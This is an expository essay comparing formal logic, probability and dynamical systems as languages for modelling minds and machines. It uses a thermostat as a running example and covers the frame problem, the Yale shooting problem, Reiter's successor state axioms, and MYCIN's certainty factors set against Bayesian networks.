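# Logic, probability and dynamical systems as languages for modelling minds and machines

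## Three mathematical languages and what the choice between them decides

Formal logic, probability theory and dynamical systems theory are three branches of mathematics that researchers use to model minds and machines. A model in formal logic is a set of sentences, each true or false, with rules for inferring one sentence from others. A probabilistic model assigns degrees of belief to the ways the world might be. A dynamical model specifies how the state of a system changes over time. Anyone modelling a reasoning person, a robot or a heating controller has to choose a kind of mathematics to write in, a *mathematical language*, before describing the system.

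Modellers tend to choose the mathematics they were trained in. The computer scientist Herbert Jaeger observes in a survey of theories of computing that computer scientists lean towards logic, cognitive scientists often prefer probability, and physicists turn to differential equations. He circulated the survey as a preprint, *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020), and published a revised version as *Towards a generalized theory comprising digital, neuromorphic and unconventional computing* (2021). He reports in both that different choices of mathematics lead to "decisively different understandings" of what computing is. In the published version he also makes the more general claim that the mathematics a modeller adopts "determines which phenomena can be modeled and which not".

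Jaeger names three schools of research, each committed to one language. Classical AI used logic. One of its first programs, the Logic Theorist, which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote in the 1950s, proved theorems by following formal rules. *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026), an American Scientist review of a book by the psychologist Tom Griffiths, describes how Simon tested the program before any machine ran it. He gave his wife, his three children and some graduate students a card each with part of the program on it, and they worked through proofs by hand. Newell and Simon later proposed that a system of rules and symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Bayesian agent modellers used probability. They treat a person or machine as an agent that holds degrees of belief, for instance about whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and revises them as evidence comes in. Cybernetics,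 the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, used differential equations. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby applied them to both the brain and its surroundings.

Jaeger distinguishes a formalism, the conventions for what one may write down, from a model, which specifies a particular piece of reality in that notation. One piece of reality can therefore have models in several formalisms. A simple example is a room thermostat that switches a heater on when the room cools to 18 degrees Celsius and off when the room warms to 20.

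### Logic

The standard textbook system is classical first-order logic. Its alphabet has names for objects, letters for properties and relations, connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if ... then") and two quantifiers, "for all" and "there exists". Its grammar rules build complex sentences from simpler ones, so the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and how they fit together, which is called *composition*. Parentheses ensure that each formula has only one reading. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives an English sentence with two readings: "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy." On one reading, John is married and at least one of the other two claims is true. On the other, John could be a bachelor if Joe is crazy.

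A sentence is true or false in a *structure*, which consists of a set of objects, their properties and the relations between them. An argument is *valid* when its conclusion is true in every structure where all its premises are true. In a derivation, each step follows from earlier ones by a rule that depends only on the form of the sentences. In first-order logic, every derivable argument is valid (soundness) and every valid argument is derivable (completeness). A machine that manipulates symbols according to their form can therefore derive any conclusion that follows from the premises, but its search may run forever when the conclusion does not follow.

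A logical model of the thermostat can be as short as one rule:

Cold(room) and Works(heater) → On(heater)

Logic can express the rule that if a room is cold and its heater works, the heater is on. A repairer who finds the room cold and the heater off can infer from the same rule that the heater does not work. With quantifiers, a single sentence can cover every room and every heater in a building.

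The rule treats a room at 17.9 and a room at 9 as equally cold, and the modeller has to know that "Cold(room)" is true before using it. The rule also leaves out time. Jaeger points out that the premises of a logical inference do not happen before the conclusion; the only relation between them is that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true too. Once the heater has warmed the room, "Cold(room)" is false, so a modeller who wants to record both that the room was cold and that it no longer is must attach a time to each fact.

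### Probability

The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933. The theory starts from a set Ω of possibilities and a function P that assigns numbers to subsets of Ω, called events. Under the three axioms, no event has a probability below 0, Ω has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. For a fair die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and the probability of an even number is 3/6.

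The *conditional probability* of A given B is a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

The probability that the die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is therefore (1/6)/(3/6), or 1/3. Writing the same ratio for P(B | A) and eliminating the common term P(A and B) yields *Bayes' rule*. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

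P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three things a probability may measure: how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident someone is, or a physical feature of the world, such as the tendency of a radium atom to decay. Models of agents mostly use probabilities to measure confidence. The axioms do not supply a prior, so the modeller has to choose one.

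Suppose that the thermostat's sensor reads 17.5, and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Calculating the probability that the room is really below 18 requires a prior. One option is a flat prior, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of temperature over a wide span, say from 0 to 35 degrees. The usual defence of a flat prior is the principle of indifference, under which alternatives deserve equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one of them. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior that is a bell curve centred on 17.5, also with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold of 18 is half a standard deviation above the centre, so the probability that the room is below 18 is about 0.69.

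A modeller who knows that the thermostat usually keeps the room near 19 might instead start from a bell curve centred on 19, again with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior is centred midway between 19 and 17.5, at 18.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the chance that the room is below 18 falls to 0.36. The two modellers have the same sensor reading but would bet differently on whether the room is below 18.

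Probability theory can represent the measurement and its error, which the logical rule could not. But the figure of 0.69 applies only to a single moment. The calculation does not determine how the temperature will change over the next hour, or whether 0.69 is high enough to justify switching on the heater. The heater decision also depends on how much worse a cold room is than an hour of wasted fuel.

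### Dynamical systems

A dynamical system has a set of possible *states* and a rule for how the state changes. When time is continuous the rule is usually a differential equation, an equation for a rate of change. Jaeger writes the general form as

dx/dt = f(x, u, a),

where x is the list of numbers that make up the state, u is the input from outside and a stands for the *parameters*, quantities that stay fixed while the state changes. For the thermostat the state is the room temperature T, the unit of time is the hour, and a plausible equation is

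dT/dt = −0.1(T − 5) + 2u.

It is 5 degrees outside. The room cools at an hourly rate of a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. The heater adds 2 degrees an hour when it is on (u = 1) and none when it is off (u = 0).

The temperature stops changing where the right-hand side is zero. With the heater on this happens at 25 degrees and with the heater off at 5. Both values are *attractors*, states towards which the system moves from nearby starting points, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a basin. Attractors can also be cycles that a system repeats, or the irregular paths of chaotic systems. From a starting temperature S, and with an attractor at A, the solution of the equation is

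T(t) = A + (S − A)e^(−0.1t).

Cooling from 20 to 18 degrees takes 10 × ln(15/13), about 1.4 hours. Warming from 18 back to 20 takes 10 × ln(7/5), about 3.4 hours. The heater therefore runs for roughly 70 per cent of each 4.8-hour cycle. The room never reaches 25 or 5 degrees because the thermostat switches first, but these two attractors determine the direction and speed of every temperature change.

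The parameters here are the loss rate of 0.1, the heater's strength of 2 and the outside temperature of 5. If the outside temperature drops to −5, the attractor with the heater on drops from 25 to 15. The room can then no longer reach 20, so the heater is always on and the temperature settles at 15 degrees instead of cycling. This change happens when the outside temperature is exactly 0, which puts the attractor at 20. A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of attractors as a parameter passes a critical value. The standard textbook example is dx/dt = ax − x³. When a is negative, every starting point leads to x = 0. When a is positive, 0 is unstable and there are two new attractors, at plus and minus the square root of a. A smooth change in a can therefore take the system from one possible outcome to two.

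Of the three descriptions of the thermostat, only the differential equation gives durations, measured in real hours. Jaeger remarks that no textbook of theoretical computer science mentions the word "second". But the equation treats T as exactly known and does not allow for a faulty reading. It also contains nothing like the repairer's inference that the heater must be broken. The modeller could add a parameter for a weak heater, but would still have to make the inference from "cold and off" to "broken" without the equation.

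### Levels of analysis

Descriptions this different need not conflict, because they may answer different questions about the same device. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated such questions into three levels. The computational level, as quoted in Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, covers the goal of the computation, why it is appropriate and the logic of the strategy. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementational level covers how this is physically carried out. A thermostat's goal is to keep the room between 18 and 20 degrees. Its procedure is to compare a reading with two thresholds while keeping track of whether the heater is on, and its material may be a bending metal strip or a chip. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not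 levels of organisation, on which a whole ranks above its parts.

Two of these languages can offer competing accounts at the same level of analysis, so the level does not decide between them. For example, one can write a thermostat's goal as a logical sentence about the temperature or as a cycle that the room should follow, and the cycle belongs to dynamics as much as the physics of heat loss does. This makes it hard to give each language a level of its own, as Griffiths roughly does in *The Laws of Thought* (2026). According to Ordinary Working Grammarian's *Book Notice* (2026), on a linguistics blog, he places logic and Bayes' rule at the computational level and neural networks at the implementational level. Dynamical systems are not among his three frameworks, although many models of neural networks consist of differential equations.

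### Three meanings of "cannot capture"

Capturing a phenomenon means representing it in a model. When people complain that a language cannot capture something, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the phenomenon is *not expressible*, so that nothing one can write in the language fits it. For example, an equation in the room temperature alone, dT/dt = F(T), has no term for the heater. At 19 degrees the room warms in one part of the cycle and cools in the other, but F gives a single rate for 19, so no choice of F produces the cycle. Williams (2017), in *Lecture 10*, proves that near a resting value of any such equation, a small deviation grows exponentially, shrinks exponentially or stays as it is, but never oscillates. Similarly, no set of first-order sentences is true in exactly those structures that contain finitely many objects.

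Often the phenomenon is *expressible only with added machinery*. The thermostat's cycle needs another variable to record whether the heater is on, because the thermostat has two thresholds. With a single threshold at 18, the heater would be "switching on and off all the time", according to the lecture notes *Hybrid automata*. Modelica University, a teaching site for a modelling language, calls such a device "stateful" because its behaviour depends on the past as well as on the present temperature. The usual solution is to combine discrete modes with differential equations, as in Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, where the first example is a thermostat. Added variables also explain how populations can oscillate. Williams couples an equation for hares to one for the lynxes that eat them, and the two populations rise and fall out of step. Logicians similarly extend their language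 when they attach times to predicates, or let quantifiers range over properties as well as objects, which is enough to define finiteness. Each extension makes the formal system harder to work with.

The last possibility is that the phenomenon is *expressible but impractical to compute*. If each of a building's 40 rooms is either cold or not, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a full probability distribution needs a weight for every one. If the rooms were independent, 40 numbers would be enough, but rooms that share walls are not independent. Modellers can draw random examples from the distribution instead of listing it, but the approximation improves only as the examples accumulate, so they have to accept less precision or spend more time.

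Jaeger's claim that the mathematics "determines" what can be modelled is too strong if it is about what can be expressed. His own survey notes that digital computers can carry out logical inference, that logic together with set theory can express all of mathematics, and that every formal model of computing is a piece of mathematics. As he grants, a digital computer can therefore simulate any of the others, except for their real-time behaviour, though the simulation may need a prohibitive amount of time, energy and hardware. His further conclusion, that none of the three languages is adequate alone for a general theory of computing, therefore has to rest on what each language can express directly and with practical resources. That claim is weaker, but it still matters to the working modeller. Someone who describes the thermostat only by the rule about cold rooms and working heaters is unlikely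 to ask how long the heater runs, because the rule has no term for duration.

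## Action and change in logic: the Yale shooting problem

"The room is cold" stops being true once somebody turns on a heater. Classical AI had to deal with such changes early on, because its founders wanted machines that reason in symbols about what to do. Newell and Simon stated the general thesis in 1976 as the physical symbol system hypothesis, which says that a *physical symbol system* has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. Such a system is a machine that stores expressions made of symbols and has processes for creating, copying and changing them. A computer is one example and, on their view, so is a person. Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* quotes their explanation that "necessary" means any system with general intelligence "will prove upon analysis to be a physical symbol system", and "sufficient" means any large enough symbol system could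 show general intelligence if organised in the right way.

The hypothesis leaves open which symbols and rules to use. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, chose logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wanted to formalise commonsense reasoning, such as working out how to get to the airport, and expected this to help even if the finished program did not prove theorems. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) describes a program that would store its knowledge as sentences, search for a strategy that it could prove would reach its goal, and then carry it out. The paper deals only with how to represent the world so that solutions follow from the facts, which it treats as a separate problem from finding those solutions.

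### The situation calculus

McCarthy and Hayes's notation is the *situation calculus*. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a whole situation, so the program holds only some facts about it. A *fluent* is a property or quantity whose value depends on the situation. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. Actions lead from one situation to another, and result(p, a, s) is the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s. The rule for opening a safe with a key is

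has(p, k, s) and fits(k, sf) and at(p, sf, s) → open(sf, result(p, opens(sf, k), s)).

If a person at a safe has a key that fits it, the safe is open after the person uses the key. This rule covers every person, key, safe and situation. The result of an action is a situation, so a modeller can describe a sequence of actions by nesting one "result" inside another.

The notation can also describe actions that nobody takes. McCarthy and Hayes imagine a Mr Smith who is offered $250 for his car. Much about the situation after the sale is undetermined, including Smith's mood, but the few facts that can be deduced about it are enough for him to refuse.

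### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that one person can have a telephone conversation with another by looking up the number in the phone book and dialling it. Their premises included that the caller has a telephone, that the other person is at home, and that dialling the number of someone at home leads to a conversation. The conclusion did not follow, because the premises are also true in structures where looking up a number makes the telephone vanish. They had to add a premise that the caller still has the telephone after consulting the book.

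Sentences of this kind are *frame axioms*, and the *frame problem* is how to represent what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. McCarthy and Hayes noted that a modeller with n actions and m fluents might have to write mn such conditions. With 50 actions and 100 fluents, that is up to about 5,000. In their lecture slides *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) count about twice as many, because they use separate axioms for fluents that stay true and fluents that stay false. Almost all of these axioms are trivial, such as one stating that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door or uses the phone.

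People normally assume that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot directly express this assumption because it is *monotonic*, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a rule that moving an object does not change its colour. If the modeller later adds that moving the object into a pot of paint does change its colour, the new sentence contradicts the rule in classical logic, and the modeller has to rewrite the rule.

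Around 1980 several researchers therefore developed *nonmonotonic* logics, in which new information can defeat an earlier conclusion. McCarthy's version, *circumscription*, uses a predicate AB, for "abnormal". One general axiom replaces all the frame axioms:

Holds(f, s) and not AB(f, e, s) → Holds(f, result(e, s)).

Any fact f that holds before an event e still holds afterwards, unless f is abnormal with respect to e. To assume as little abnormal change as possible, the reasoner considers only *minimal* structures, those that satisfy the axioms and whose set of abnormal cases cannot be made smaller.

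### Load, wait, shoot

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this idea on a very short story. They worked at Yale, and the example became the Yale shooting problem. A man, whom later accounts call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots Fred. The axioms are:

1. Fred is alive in the initial situation, S0.
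2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, then after a shot Fred is dead, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting.
4. The general axiom above: facts persist unless they are abnormal.

Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 the one after waiting and S3 the one after shooting. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should still be loaded in S2 and Fred should be dead in S3.

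Unless abnormality is minimised, the axioms entail little more than that Fred is alive in S0 and the gun is loaded in S1. They allow any fact to be abnormal with respect to any event, so they don't determine whether Fred is alive or the gun is loaded in S2 and S3.

With minimisation, at least one abnormality has to remain somewhere in the story. In S2 the gun is either loaded or not. If it is loaded, axiom 3 makes Fred's being alive abnormal with respect to the shooting. If it is not, then it was loaded in S1 and has stopped being loaded, and axiom 4 allows that only if its being loaded was abnormal with respect to waiting. Each option needs just one abnormality:

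| | Expected structure | Unloading structure |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The abnormality | the shot ends Fred's life | waiting unloads the gun |

Reasoning forward in time leads to the expected structure, in which the gun stays loaded because nothing forces an exception, and the shot then has to be abnormal. The other structure comes from reasoning backward from the assumption that Fred survives the shot normally. By axiom 3, the gun then cannot have been loaded in S2, so something abnormal happened while the shooter waited.

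Circumscription ranks one structure above another only if the first structure's abnormal cases are a proper subset of the second's. Here neither set contains the other, so both structures are minimal. Circumscription permits only conclusions that are true in both. We can therefore conclude that Fred is alive until the shot, but we cannot conclude whether he survives it.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic, in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and with a different representation of time. The expected structure is the one whose abnormality comes as late as possible. Yoav Shoham called this property *chronological minimality* and built a logic around it, and Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a modeller could give priority to earlier moments. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference for late abnormalities can be wrong, since after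 a wait of several years it would be reasonable to expect an unloaded gun. They also objected that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," which the modeller picks because it gives the desired answer and then encodes in logic.

### Reiter's successor state axioms

Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 needs no defaults. For each property, the modeller lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and assumes that the lists are complete. Suppose that the gun story also has an action of unloading. Leaving out the person who acts, two axioms are enough:

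Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load or (Loaded(s) and a ≠ unload)

Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) and not (a = shoot and Loaded(s))

The double arrow means "if and only if", so the gun is loaded after an action exactly when the action was loading, or when the gun was already loaded and the action was not unloading. If we also state that loading, waiting, shooting and unloading are four different actions, we can prove in ordinary first-order logic that Fred dies. The gun is loaded in S1 because the action was loading, and it is still loaded in S2 because waiting is not unloading. Fred is not alive in S3 because the action was shooting and the gun was loaded. The unloading structure violates the first axiom.

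Each property needs one such *successor state axiom*, so the domain with 100 properties needs 100 of them, plus 50 axioms for when each action is possible and some to keep the actions distinct. Brachman and Levesque point out that the axioms also stay short as long as few actions affect any given property.

Reiter's approach assumes completeness, meaning that the axioms cover every action that can change a given fact. If a friend of Fred's unloads the gun while the shooter waits, and the model has no such action, the axioms still imply that Fred dies. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, a forerunner of Reiter's approach, conceded that there may be no uniform way to decide what can affect what in a given domain, and thought that probabilistic methods looked promising for that problem. Reiter's method also requires each action to have a determinate effect. Indirect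 effects are awkward too. When someone walks into a room, the shirt they are wearing moves with them, and the axiom for the shirt's location has to allow for that.

Defaults later came back into favour. Lifschitz (2015), in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, observes that the Yale example never tested the default that Reiter had proposed for the frame problem in 1980. Under that default, a property that holds before an action also holds afterwards if it is consistent to assume so. In 1987 researchers discovered that rules in the programming language Prolog behave much like Reiter's defaults. Such rules run in one direction only. The unloading structure depends on using axiom 3 backwards, from "Fred survived" to "the gun was not loaded", and a one-way rule from a loaded gun to a death does not support that step.

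By 2001 the frame default was part of a Space Shuttle program, the RCS Advisor, which checked whether the crew could still manoeuvre the craft when parts of its control system had failed. Flipping a switch set off a chain of indirect effects, and Lifschitz explains that defaults handled these more easily than complete lists of causes did. Hanks and McDermott were right that minimising abnormality does not give the intended conclusions by itself, but they were too pessimistic in doubting that nonmonotonic logic could handle such reasoning.

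### The philosophers' frame problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Philosophers had meanwhile given the same name to a different question. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly faithful to the world when it acts. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate.

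A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard has to update the cup's location, but not the room temperature or the location of the teapot. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with a few hundred facts can check them all, but one with as much knowledge as a person cannot do so every time it moves an arm. Programmers usually change the facts that the action obviously affects and leave the rest alone. Fodor asked how the robot could know that it had changed enough, and compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

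Relevance depends on the task, which complicates the obvious answer of considering only what is relevant. After a robot picks up a cup, it matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, or that the shelf underneath is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. Rules for relevance would need further rules to recognise which task or context applies, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an infinite regress. Defenders of classical AI reply that people also miss consequences, as novice chess players do, so a robot needs only a good enough cut-off. Fodor objects that this does not explain where to put the cut-off.

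Successor state axioms do not help with the broad frame problem, because whoever writes them has already decided which properties and actions matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI objects that the broad reading turns the frame problem into the whole problem of formalising common sense and loses touch with the logical problem. That is a fair objection to the name, but the broad question remains a real one for anyone who takes McCarthy's programme as a route to general intelligence, since a general reasoner cannot rely on a programmer to choose a small vocabulary for each task.

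### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the whole approach, arguing in 1991 papers that a robot can act competently without a central description of the world or a reasoning module that consults it. His robots had layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that linked sensors fairly directly to motors. Such a robot does not need to infer that a wall is still there after it turns, because it can sense the wall again. It has no stored sentences to update, so the logical frame problem does not arise. The thermostat works the same way on a much smaller scale, reading the temperature without predicting it.

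Dreyfus, also a critic of classical AI, replied that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". They respond to fixed features of their surroundings and cannot tell when a change of context makes something else important. A defender of McCarthy could add that he and Hayes wanted an intelligent program to work out, among other things, what will happen if it does a certain action. A robot cannot learn this by sensing until the action is over, which is too late if the action is pulling a trigger. Brooks's robots are good evidence that much competent behaviour needs no logical description. They do not show that planning can do without some representation of actions not yet taken, though this need not consist of logical sentences.

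### What logic captures directly and what had to be added

In each version of the situation calculus, one sentence covers every person, object and situation of a given kind, including ones the modeller never thought of. A program can also derive the outcome of any sequence of actions from rules for single actions, and Brachman and Levesque show how to define conditional and repeated actions from the same basic ones. A proof holds in every case that its premises allow. For example, McCarthy and Hayes consider a strategy of walking home by going 17 blocks south, turning right and continuing to Chestnut Street. A proof that the strategy works covers every city that fits the premises, however far it is from the turn to Chestnut Street. One premise is that this distance is finite, and they note that expressing it may require going beyond first-order logic.

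Handling defaults required adding to the situation calculus either a nonmonotonic logic or an assumption that the modeller knows every cause of change. The basic situation calculus also orders situations without giving them durations. McCarthy and Hayes could attach a clock reading to each situation and write the law of falling bodies as a logical sentence, but that sentence contains the formula for the height at each moment, which physicists had already obtained by solving an equation of motion. In *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, McDermott (1982) complained that AI had neglected continuous change and built a logic that included it. Later researchers combined logic with differential equations.

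Degrees of belief were the hardest to fit in. McCarthy and Hayes accepted that their notation would eventually need statements about probabilities, but they opposed attaching a number to every sentence. They did not see how to do this for sentences with "for all" or "there exists", and they thought people ordinarily lack the information to supply the numbers. They proposed an operator "normally" instead. With it, a reasoner can state that dialling someone who is at home normally leads to a conversation, without listing every exception, such as a torn page in the phone book or a sudden illness. The operator gives no way to compare how likely these exceptions are. By the end of the 1980s, according to the encyclopedia's entry on logic-based AI, numerical probabilities were clearly preferable to nonmonotonic logic in many applications.

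### Proofs that machines find and check

McCarthy and Hayes described a second program alongside their reasoner, the "Missouri program", whose motto was "Show me". A person would give it the steps of a proof, and it would check each one rather than search for a proof itself, then act once the proof was complete. Mathematicians now use AI in a similar arrangement, with a learned model supplying the steps.

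A mathematician or another model first writes the statement to prove in a formal language such as Lean, whose rules a computer can apply. The learned model then proposes steps, a small program checks whether each one follows by the rules, and the model uses the errors to try again. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, practised on millions of formal problems and learned from the proofs that passed the checker. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. By 2026 AI systems were settling open research questions and producing machine-checked proofs of the answers.

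This arrangement works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A search in first-order logic may never end, and the rules of inference do not indicate which of the countless permitted steps is worth taking. The learned model chooses steps using patterns in earlier proofs. It can often be wrong, because checking a finished proof is mechanical and takes comparatively little computation. The result does not depend on trusting the model, and a correct proof covers every case of the theorem, which no number of successful tests could do.

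A proof checker does not check the translation into formal language. It would accept the proof from Reiter's axioms that Fred dies, whether or not the gun was actually loaded. Hanks and McDermott spotted the flaw in their axioms only because they already knew what should happen to Fred, and anyone reading a formal theorem must likewise compare it with the intended one.

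## Medical diagnosis: from rules to probabilities

Reiter's axioms prove that Fred dies because every premise in the story is certain, but doctors rarely have such premises. When a patient may have meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, the doctor often has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the microbe, and most findings fit more than one microbe. In the 1970s Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised on such cases. It kept the if-then form of logical rules and gave each rule a number for its strength.

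### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

A typical rule is that if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a particular laboratory stain) and grows in clumps, then it is Staphylococcus. The rule has a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 and 1. A factor of 1 means the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 means it disproves the hypothesis, and 0 means it makes no difference. The factor measures a change in belief, so a factor of 0.7 does not mean the hypothesis is 70 per cent probable.

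Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted to avoid the assumptions of the probabilistic programs of the time, which researchers nicknamed "idiot Bayes". Those programs assumed that a patient has exactly one disease from a list and that the findings are independent given the disease. These assumptions made the programs practical to build but were often inaccurate, as the computer scientist David Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

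MYCIN combined its factors with a few simple formulas:

- If two rules support the same hypothesis with positive factors x and y, the result is x + y − xy. Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.95, because the first leaves a gap of 0.5 to certainty and the second closes 90 per cent of it.
- If one factor is positive and the other negative, the result is (x + y) divided by 1 minus the smaller of their sizes. Factors of 0.8 and −0.5 give 0.6.
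- If the conclusion of one rule is the evidence for another, the factors are multiplied.
- If a rule needs several findings together, the smallest of their factors counts.

Suppose chest pain together with shortness of breath points to a heart attack with a factor of 0.9. A patient's grimace suggests chest pain (0.7), and a hand at the throat suggests shortness of breath (0.9). Multiplying the smaller of these two factors, 0.7, by the rule's 0.9 gives 0.63 for a heart attack.

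### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. With the treatment each patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

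The raters found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, a higher share than for any human prescriber. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5 per cent and ranged from 42.5 to 62.5. The actual treatments scored 57.5 per cent and the student's scored 30 per cent. MYCIN's prescriptions covered the microbe in every treatable case, while two of the five specialists each failed to do so in one case.

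The comparison used only ten cases, and MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, against 50 for the best-rated specialist. The evaluation also tested the choice of drugs, not the certainty factors. Yu and colleagues attributed the result to a knowledge base that covered meningitis more fully than most physicians could, a systematic procedure that never left out a rare disease, and frequent updates. They did not list certainty factors as a reason, so a program can prescribe well even if its method of calculating certainty is faulty.

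### What the factors assume

The arithmetic did have a fault. Shortliffe and Buchanan first defined a positive factor as the fraction of the gap between the prior and 1 that the evidence closes, and a negative factor as the fraction of the prior that it removes. In *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed that under this definition the final belief depends on the order of the evidence. With a prior of 0.4 and factors of 0.7 and −0.5, the belief ends at 0.41 if the positive evidence comes first and at 0.76 if it comes second.

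Heckerman then worked in the other direction. He kept the properties that the factors were supposed to have, such as independence from order, and looked for probabilistic quantities that have them. All of these quantities turned out to depend on the *likelihood ratio*,

λ = P(E | H) / P(E | not H),

which is how much more probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule has a simple form in these terms: the odds on H after the evidence are λ times the odds before. If a positive certainty factor is 1 − 1/λ, MYCIN's formula for two supporting rules follows exactly. Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and 10, the ratios multiply to 20, and 1 − 1/20 is 0.95.

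Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among cases where H is true and among cases where H is false. The second condition almost always fails when there are more than two possible diseases. Suppose a patient has measles or one of two other diseases, and fever and rash are independent among patients with each disease. If one of the other two diseases usually causes both signs and the other usually causes neither, a fever makes a rash more likely among patients without measles. Certainty factors therefore rest on stronger assumptions than the "idiot Bayes" programs they were meant to improve on. The network of rules must also have no loops, so that only one path leads from a finding to a hypothesis. Heckerman noted that real applications rarely meet these conditions.

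Before Heckerman, Adams (1976) showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that a substantial part of MYCIN's certainty-factor model was equivalent to probability theory with an assumption of independence. The match is looser for chains of rules. In 1985 Heckerman concluded that MYCIN's formula for chains had no probabilistic interpretation, but in his later article he called it a close approximation.

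### Bayesian networks and explaining away

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a cycle. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing to it. A missing arrow represents an assumption of independence. The probability of any complete set of values for the variables is the product of one entry from each table.

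Consider two independent diseases, A and B, each with probability 0.01, and a symptom that appears exactly when at least one of them is present. The network has an arrow from each disease to the symptom, and the tables give four cases:

| Disease A | Disease B | Probability | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.0001 | yes |
| present | absent | 0.0099 | yes |
| absent | present | 0.0099 | yes |
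| absent | absent | 0.9801 | no |

The symptom has a probability of 0.0199, the sum of the first three rows. A is present in the first two, which sum to 0.01, so the probability of A given the symptom is 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.50. If a test then shows that B is present, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of A falls to 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01. This is the same as before the examination, because B accounts for the symptom. Researchers call this *explaining away*. The two diseases are independent in the population but not among people with the symptom.

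A rule "symptom, therefore suspect A" can get the first step right. Among people without A the symptom has a probability of 0.01, so the likelihood ratio is 100 and the certainty factor is 0.99. The symptom raises the odds on A from 1:99 to 100:99, a probability of 0.50. But when the test finds B, the rule still applies with the same weight, so the probability of A stays at 0.50. Heckerman's condition fails here because, among people without A, one in a hundred has the symptom overall but everyone with B has it.

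The computer scientist Judea Pearl traced this failure to two properties that rules have in logic. A logical rule such as "parallel lines never meet" applies to two parallel lines however we learned that they are parallel (*detachment*) and whatever else we know (*locality*). Uncertain rules have neither property. A program with the rules "B, therefore the symptom" and "the symptom, therefore suspect A" would suspect A as soon as it learned of B, because the second rule applies however the program came to believe in the symptom. An extra rule "B, therefore not A", with a factor of −0.99, would fix this when a doctor has seen the symptom. But if a test finds B before anyone has looked for the symptom, that rule on its own lowers the probability of A to 0.0001, although the diseases are independent. Heckerman concludes that an accurate rule-based system needs a rule for every combination of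 observations.

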